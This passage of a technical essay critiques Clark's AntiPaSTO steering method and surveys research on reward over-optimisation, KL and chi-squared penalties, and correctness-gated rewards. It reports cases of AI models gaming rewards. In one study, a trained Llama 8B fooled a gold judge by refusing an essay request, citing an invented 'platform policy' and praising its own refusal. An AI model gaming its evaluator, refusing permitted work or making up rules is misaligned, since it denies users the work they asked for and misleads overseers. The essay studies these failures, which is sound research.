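Clark found that the ordering constraint could also prevent learning. It produces unstable gradients until the adapter has learned some useful rotation, so Clark leaves it off for the first half of training. Turning it on from the start lowered the main evaluation score, F1, from about 15 to below 1.

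Besides the blocked gradient described earlier, the score has another safeguard in how it weights dimensions. Each dimension's weight is the gap between the two settings' averages divided by √(σ₊² + σ₋² + 0.0025), where the σ terms measure the scatter. The constant 0.0025 keeps the weight from becoming very large when the scatter is tiny. With a gap of 0.2, for instance, the weight can't exceed 4.

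The adapter limits what the optimiser can do. It breaks each weight matrix into input directions, output directions and a strength for each pair, then rotates the input directions through a limited angle and adjusts the strengths. Reversing the sign of the coefficient reverses the rotation exactly. Clark also tried LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, and several of its relatives. LoRA adds a product of two small matrices to each weight matrix. LoRA and its relatives all either gamed the objective or failed to learn, even when Clark limited how far they could stretch an activation. Preference-based losses, including DPO, collapsed when Clark applied them to activations.

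Clark's list of failures documents several cases in which an optimiser gamed an internal objective. These results are hard to reconcile with a comment Clark made under the name wassname, that internal objectives have "little to no documented cases of reward hacking". The comment's example was RepEng, a tool that normally computes a direction from examples without a search, so there is no optimiser to game the objective.

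### What removing the barrier shows

The strongest evidence for the barrier is Clark's ablation on Gemma 3 1B, which removed or replaced one component at a time. Clark ran each version with three random seeds, except the one without rotation, which had two. The measure is Clark's Steering F1, scored out of 100. It rewards flips in the intended direction on questions about honesty, subtracts flips in the wrong direction, and penalises flips on unrelated questions.

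| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| No TV barrier | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Random subspace for the score | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
| No weighting of dimensions | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| No change to strengths | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| Random choice of directions to adapt | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| LoRA in place of the adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| No rotation | 0.2 |

The barrier made a large difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 27 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with three seeds. The same calculation doesn't establish a benefit from the subspace, the weighting or the strengths. Clark argues that the weighting also makes results more stable, with scores spanning 4.7 points across seeds instead of 22.7. But three scores that span 4.7 points can't have a standard deviation above 2.7, and the table lists 5.5, so the spans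 must come from other runs or be wrong.

The full method's score also varies between experiments. It is 21.4 here, 31.2 ± 5.3 in the main results for the same model, and about 15 in the ordering-constraint comparison. The 16-point drop from removing the barrier is not much larger than the gap between these scores, although the comparison within the ablation should be fair if its settings were the same.

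Without the barrier, only the ordering rule limits how far predictions can drift, so the experiment shows that some further constraint is useful. It doesn't show that TV is better than KL, because no version in the table uses KL. The barrier also differs from a simple KL penalty in at least two other ways, since its budget varies with entropy and it emphasises the worst tokens. Any of these three differences, or a combination, could explain why it succeeded where the earlier penalties failed.

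Testing all eight combinations of KL or TV, a fixed or entropy-based budget, and an average or LogSumExp would separate these causes. With three seeds each, that is 24 training runs. Clark reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one GPU, so the runs would need little compute on a model a quarter of that size. A fair comparison would also require a separate search for a good weight for each version, which would add to the compute.

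It is also unclear whether the version without the barrier produced degenerate output. The ablation reports only the combined F1, which falls if the adapter causes fewer correct flips, more unwanted flips or badly formed answers. An adapter that produced fluent text but didn't control honesty could also have a low F1.

### The claimed guarantees

Clark also offers a mathematical argument that staying within the budget keeps whole texts coherent, based on two bounds. One concerns the chance that steered and unsteered texts differ:

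P(texts differ) ≤ θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T

This is correct if the budget holds at every token. For any two distributions with a TV distance of θ, we can draw one token from each so that the two match with probability 1 − θ. Adding up the chances of a mismatch at each token gives the bound. The bound is informative only while this sum is below 1, since no probability can exceed 1. The sum passes 1 after 11 tokens at zero entropy, where each token adds 0.095, and after 3 tokens at an entropy of 2 nats.

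The tighter bound used earlier, which multiplies together each token's chance of a match, is hardly more useful, since at zero entropy it allows a 99% chance of a difference after 50 tokens. Neither bound gives any assurance about answers longer than a few words. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, though, since steering is meant to change the text, and the adapter may use much less than its budget.

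The budget also applies only to the training prompts. Once the steered model writes a token that the training text didn't contain, it is in a context where nobody measured TV. Clark acknowledges this and cites work suggesting that language models often recover from such disturbances. This recovery makes the bound pessimistic in some cases, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular adapter.

The other bound is wrong. Clark claims that the steered model's perplexity is at most e^(2θ) times the unsteered model's, where θ is now the average budget. The proof assumes that if TV is small, the two models' log-probabilities for every token must be close. But TV limits the difference between two probabilities, and their ratio can be very large even when the difference is small.

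Suppose that steering lowers one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and spreads the rest over the other tokens in proportion. The TV is 0.0099, so the claimed maximum ratio is e^0.0198, or 1.020. On text drawn from the unsteered model, the mean NLL rises by

0.01 × log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362

which makes the actual ratio e^0.0362, or about 1.037. The increase in NLL is nearly twice what the bound allows. If the token's probability fell to zero, the TV would be 0.01 and the perplexity of any text containing that token would be infinite.

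The sum in this example is the KL divergence of the unsteered distribution from the steered one. On text drawn from the unsteered model, the expected rise in NLL always equals that KL, so limiting KL provides the perplexity guarantee that Clark wanted from TV. The barrier may still perform well in training, but the failed proof removes the theoretical reason to expect it to protect perplexity better than KL would.

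### Whether the optimiser found a way round it

Clark says the barrier was eventually strong enough that the model couldn't find any holes in it, but the evaluation could easily have missed some. Clark tested the adapter on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty and self-interest. A typical question is whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. This is a demanding test of transfer because the training prompts contain no dilemmas. But the model answers only yes or no, so the test can't detect text that starts looping or becomes incoherent after the first few words.

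F1 includes one indirect check on the form of the answer. Clark multiplies it by a factor based on what the paper calls probability mass, and treats a low mass as a sign of weak steering. But the mass seems to be the probability that the model answers "Yes" or "No" at all, since it is 0.99 for a baseline that flipped no answers. It was 0.95 with the adapter, which suggests that the model still gave a valid answer token but does not show whether longer outputs stayed coherent.

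Clark gives one worked example with free text, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model. A person who is late for work after a party asks whether to tell the boss a white lie. The score, which is positive when the model favours yes, was 1.125 when steered towards honesty, 0.625 without steering and 1.000 when steered towards dishonesty. Clark describes this change as smooth and monotonic, but steering in either direction raised the score, which is the failure that the ordering constraint should prevent. All three answers were fluent and recommended the lie. Clark takes the stable NLL of 3.9 to 4.1 nats as confirmation of coherence. That may well be right, but the example also shows that a stable NLL is weak evidence that steering worked.

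*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* illustrates broader testing. It uses token-by-token steering of the kind described in the previous section, and tests one honesty direction in four settings. When the model was told to lie, steering raised its honesty rate from 53.6% to 81.2%. In the social deduction game Among Us, steering raised the honest side's win rate from 49% to 95%. The other two settings used models trained to be dishonest and models whose dishonesty came from emergent misalignment. These results don't support Clark's barrier, but a flaw hidden in yes-or-no answers would have been much more likely to show up in these four settings.

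Results on larger models add to the doubt. With default settings, training on models above 4 billion parameters often failed altogether, and Clark reports the best results of a limited search instead:

| Model | AntiPaSTO F1 | Prompting F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, best run | 43.9 | 17.2 |
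| Llama 3.1 8B, best run | 9.4 | 19.9 |

The same settings could succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Clark attributes this mainly to limited computing time, which is plausible for Gemma 12B but doesn't explain the result on Llama, where prompting did twice as well. A run in which the optimiser learns nothing also provides little evidence about the barrier, because an optimiser that can't find a good solution is unlikely to find one that exploits a hole in the barrier. The evidence that there are no holes therefore comes mostly from small models.

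The side effects are the most serious problem. Clark included control questions that honesty shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic and whether to choose blue or red. On Gemma 3 1B, the adapter flipped 29.9% of the honesty answers in the intended direction and 1.9% in the wrong direction. According to the paper, it also flipped 47.0% of the control answers, about three and a half times as many as prompting, which flipped 13.4%. Clark's informal summary of the experiment instead gives 2.1% for the adapter and 8.2% for prompting, which would mean the adapter caused about a quarter as many side effects. All the other numbers in the summary match the paper.

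The higher number is probably correct because it fits the paper's other results. In 14 of the 15 models, the adapter flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers in the intended direction. Clark's formula for F1 doesn't show which number is correct, since neither reproduces the reported 31.2 from the published rates. A Meetup announcement for a talk by Clark advertises "fewer side effects" than prompting. The paper's tables support that for eight of the 15 models, mostly ones in which the adapter had little effect on honesty, but not for the 1B model in the headline result.

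The barrier allows such flips. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% on a two-way question. The entropy is 0.61 nats and the budget is 0.253, so the adapter can lower "Yes" to 45% and reverse the answer without any penalty. If "Yes" starts at 90%, the adapter can only lower it to about 70%. An adapter that kept to the same budget on the test questions could therefore flip uncertain answers on any subject without flipping confident ones. However, Clark measures TV only on the training prompts, and the loss, unlike the losses in some of the KL methods, has no term for unrelated questions.

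In the abstract of the version listed for ICML 2026, Clark reports that the method beat prompting on five of six value axes, whereas the original test covered only honesty. Clark also claims only preliminary evidence of control in both directions where prompting leads to refusal, which is more cautious than the claim in the preprint.

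## Evidence from training language models on rewards

Clark's ablation used one 1-billion-parameter model and two or three seeds per version, and few other steering studies test for gaming at all. Reward training has a longer record. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model's weights so that the texts it writes score higher, and they usually add a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as

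maximise the average of R(x, y) − β × KL(p‖p_ref)

where R is the score of answer y to prompt x, p is the model in training and p_ref is the model before reward training. The score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while each token adds its own penalty of about β × (log p − log p_ref). Most steering penalties use fixed text, but this one applies to text the model has just written.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says the penalty is used to steady training, keep text fluent and reduce gaming of the reward. The evidence is weakest that it reduces gaming.

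### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true score to compare with the optimised one, and human ratings cost too much to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of up to 90,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

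They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and a score of zero is the starting model's average. Both gold-score curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The fitted gold score returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL with best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times with reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning peak came at 10 nats, the gold score would be back at its starting level by about 74 nats.

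The KL penalty did not improve this curve. At any given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, and Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing a penalty weight amounts to choosing a stopping point, and finding a good one still requires some measure of the true score.

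A developer also cannot assume that a KL value that is safe for one optimiser is safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL. A steering vector may be that kind of change.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, the gold score would rise half a point for each point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gold score's fall after its peak to the proxy becoming less accurate as the texts become less like its training data. The gold score can fall for this reason even without the heavy-tailed errors in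 the theorem by Kwa and colleagues.

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, which include DPO. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not eliminate the over-optimisation. There is no obvious reason why BiPO vectors would be exempt.

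### Newer tests of the KL limit

How much KL is safe should depend on how much data the score rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K the KL allowance, M the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When K is small, the allowance limits the gain. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data limit it, and more KL brings nothing except the risk of over-optimisation.

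They tested how the amount of data affects the peak gain, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve fitted only slightly better than one in log M (R² = 0.992 against 0.990), but its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

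The natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, so even the largest dataset would justify an allowance of about 13 nats for a whole answer, or 0.04 nats per token over 300 tokens. Steering objectives often use between one and a few hundred examples, which suggests a tight limit, although the theorem covers preference comparisons and not contrastive pairs. Aouad and colleagues also trained no language model against their proxies. They selected or reweighted answers that the reference model had already written, which is a milder form of optimisation than gradient descent.

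In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then ran full training of language models against these judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model trained against them gamed the score. Most reached the maximum of 9 from the training judge while the gold judge's rating fell. Larger judges delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

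Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to fool both those judges and the gold judge. The gold judge's ratings rose, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a trained Llama 8B refused, citing "platform policy", then printed a marker for the end of its response, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned such essays. It did much the same in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. This model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, which put it above Gemini 2.5.

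This matters for steering because many of the studies above use a judge model to assess coherence or the target behaviour. High agreement with a better judge does not guarantee that a judge is safe to optimise against. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet models trained against the larger judge still gamed it in the ordinary way. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only reading the outputs revealed the second kind of gaming.

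A penalty can also do harm when training is going well. In a reward-training experiment with checkable answers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training alone reduced hacking under some conditions. Under those conditions, raising the KL weight to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the model towards the starting model's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if training would otherwise reach a worse mixture. *GARDO* similarly notes that the score does not cause hacking where it ranks two samples correctly, so a penalty has nothing to prevent in those cases.

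### Chi-squared compared with KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask which distance would give a guarantee. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and they say that hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Their preferred distance is the chi-squared divergence,

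χ²(p‖q) = Σ p²/q − 1

which equals e^D₂ − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence with α = 2. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio p/q, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. In the earlier example of an event raised from one in a billion to 10%, where KL was only 1.75 nats, chi-squared is about 10 million.

If r is the correlation, and we measure each gain in standard deviations under the starting model, they prove that

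true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, and a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the bound is negative. If r is 0.3 instead, even a proxy gain of 0.9 is not enough. A developer could estimate r by having people rate a sample of unsteered answers, so this bound is more usable than most.

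Laidlaw and colleagues measured the distance between two policies in two ways: by comparing the choices they make in each situation, and by comparing the situations and choices that come up over a whole run. They tested both measures on a language model, using a larger reward model to provide the true score, and on several control problems, including insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients.

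| Method | Language model | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on choices | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL over whole runs | same as on choices | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared over whole runs | same as on choices | −47.6 |

For the language model, either penalty was far better than none. Chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL result over five seeds (0.27). Chi-squared varied less between seeds and worked over a wider range of penalty weights. The table uses the best weight for each method, which a developer would struggle to find without seeing the true reward. It also omits an unpenalised run stopped at its peak, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' comparison of the penalty to early stopping.

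In insulin dosing, whether the distance between policies was measured over individual choices or over the states they led to mattered much more than the formula used. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time stays close to the starting policy on every choice, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The two measurements agree for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that acts over many turns. A steered coding agent could stay within a per-token limit at every step of a 120-turn run and still end in a state the unsteered agent would almost never reach.

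### Rewards that count only after success

If a program can check the answer, a developer can build that check into the score. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. The main reward was F1, which measured the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added a reward for basing answers on retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

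At first Verma simply summed these terms. At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the reward had climbed to around 0.50, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look like a careful researcher, which was easier than answering correctly. At step 1,302, training collapsed, and the agent produced outputs so long that they were cut off. With the length limit doubled, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

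Verma's remedy was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (secondary terms)

where σ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose that good conduct is worth 0.6 in secondary rewards:

| Answer | F1 | Secondary terms | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but well sourced | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
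| Half right, poorly sourced | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right and well sourced | 1 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

The simple sum ranks the wrong answer above the half-right one, and the gate reverses that order. Changing the weights in the sum would only change which mixture of secondary rewards lets an incorrect answer score well.

The formula cancels the penalties as well as the rewards when the answer is wrong, so an agent that has no chance of being right can search any number of times without penalty. The penalties also need a limit, because a fully correct answer scores below zero, and so worse than a wrong one, if its penalties add up to more than about 1.37.

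Verma also warns that the gate gives no signal when correct answers are rare. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time and writes 16 answers per prompt, all 16 fail in 85% of cases. The agent learns nothing from these groups because every reward is zero. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

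The case for the gate is logically strong, but the measurements behind it are shaky. In a later comparison, a version without the gate did worse but did not collapse, while one rewarded on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps, so the gate alone doesn't explain which runs collapsed. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that prompted the gate.

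A likelihood gate checks something quite different:

| Output | Likelihood gate | Correctness gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in ordinary prose | passes | passes |
| Fluent wrong answer | passes | fails |
| Right answer after garbled reasoning | fails | passes |
| Endless loop with no answer | passes, unless there is a lower limit | fails |

At the start of a search, the unsteered model's text normally passes a likelihood gate, but its answers may fail a correctness gate. A developer can combine the two by scoring only correct answers and then discarding vectors whose text is too improbable. But a correctness gate needs a reliable check. An agent that can tamper with its tests can pass by cheating, and no program can check for traits such as compassion.

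### Steering vectors trained on checkable answers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, bring reward training and steering together. They freeze a model, add a vector of zeros after every layer, and train only these vectors on maths problems. For each problem the model writes 16 solutions, and a program checks the final answers. The optimiser changes the vectors in the direction

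average of (r − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

where r is the reward for solution y and b is the average reward for that problem. Solutions that beat the average become more likely and the rest less likely. The gradient passes only through the model's probabilities, so the checker doesn't need to be differentiable.

Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks. "Greedy" means that the model always picks the likeliest token instead of drawing one at random.

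| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, random sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Unsteered, greedy | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vectors at every layer, random sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained, random sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The steering vectors scored within a point of full training on both models, but part of their gain comes from making the output less random. Greedy decoding without steering recovers 37% of the vectors' improvement on Qwen and 70% on Llama.

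The paper's stated objective has no KL term, and the researchers used no weight decay, which would have limited the vectors' length. They report no collapse into degenerate output, but they don't measure fluency, so the evidence is indirect. A model that looped or wrote nonsense would rarely reach a correct final answer, so the checker partly tests coherence, but only up to the point where the model gives its answer.

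Some of what the vectors learned is simple. On Qwen, a single vector at the last layer raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, mostly by making "To" the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompt gave about three-quarters of that improvement. The answers were correct more often, so this isn't gaming if the developer wanted more correct answers. But the higher score isn't evidence that the vector taught the model to reason.

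### Whether few parameters limit gaming

Vectors at all 28 layers of the Qwen model contain roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, compared with over 7 billion weights. They may still be able to game a reward, although a vector can't easily learn a separate trick for each situation. Sinii and colleagues saw a sign of this limitation in Llama, where the last-layer vector makes "Step" more likely as the first word. With greedy sampling, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbed later tokens.

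But training those 100,000 numbers achieved about 97% of the accuracy gain from full training on Qwen, so there is little reason to think that it could produce legitimate improvements and not illegitimate ones. Gaming the reward often doesn't require a different trick for each prompt either. The Llama model that fooled gpt-oss-120b used one routine for every prompt, and it seems that a vector could easily provide a constant push towards refusing and then praising the refusal. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by almost the same amount, which is weak evidence that size matters less than one might expect.

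Having few parameters could even make gaming worse. *Wrong the Same Way* compared a policy that shares its parameters across prompts with one that learns each prompt separately. In some conditions, the shared policy's hacking rate reached 100% and its accuracy fell to zero, while the separate policy always hacked less than its starting model. A steering vector is an extreme case of sharing, so a cheat learned on a few prompts may spread to all the others.

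I therefore think a small parameter count limits how selective the reward gaming can be, but not how much of it occurs.

One could measure the difference directly by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment but training a steering vector instead of the full model, then plotting the gold score against KL for both.
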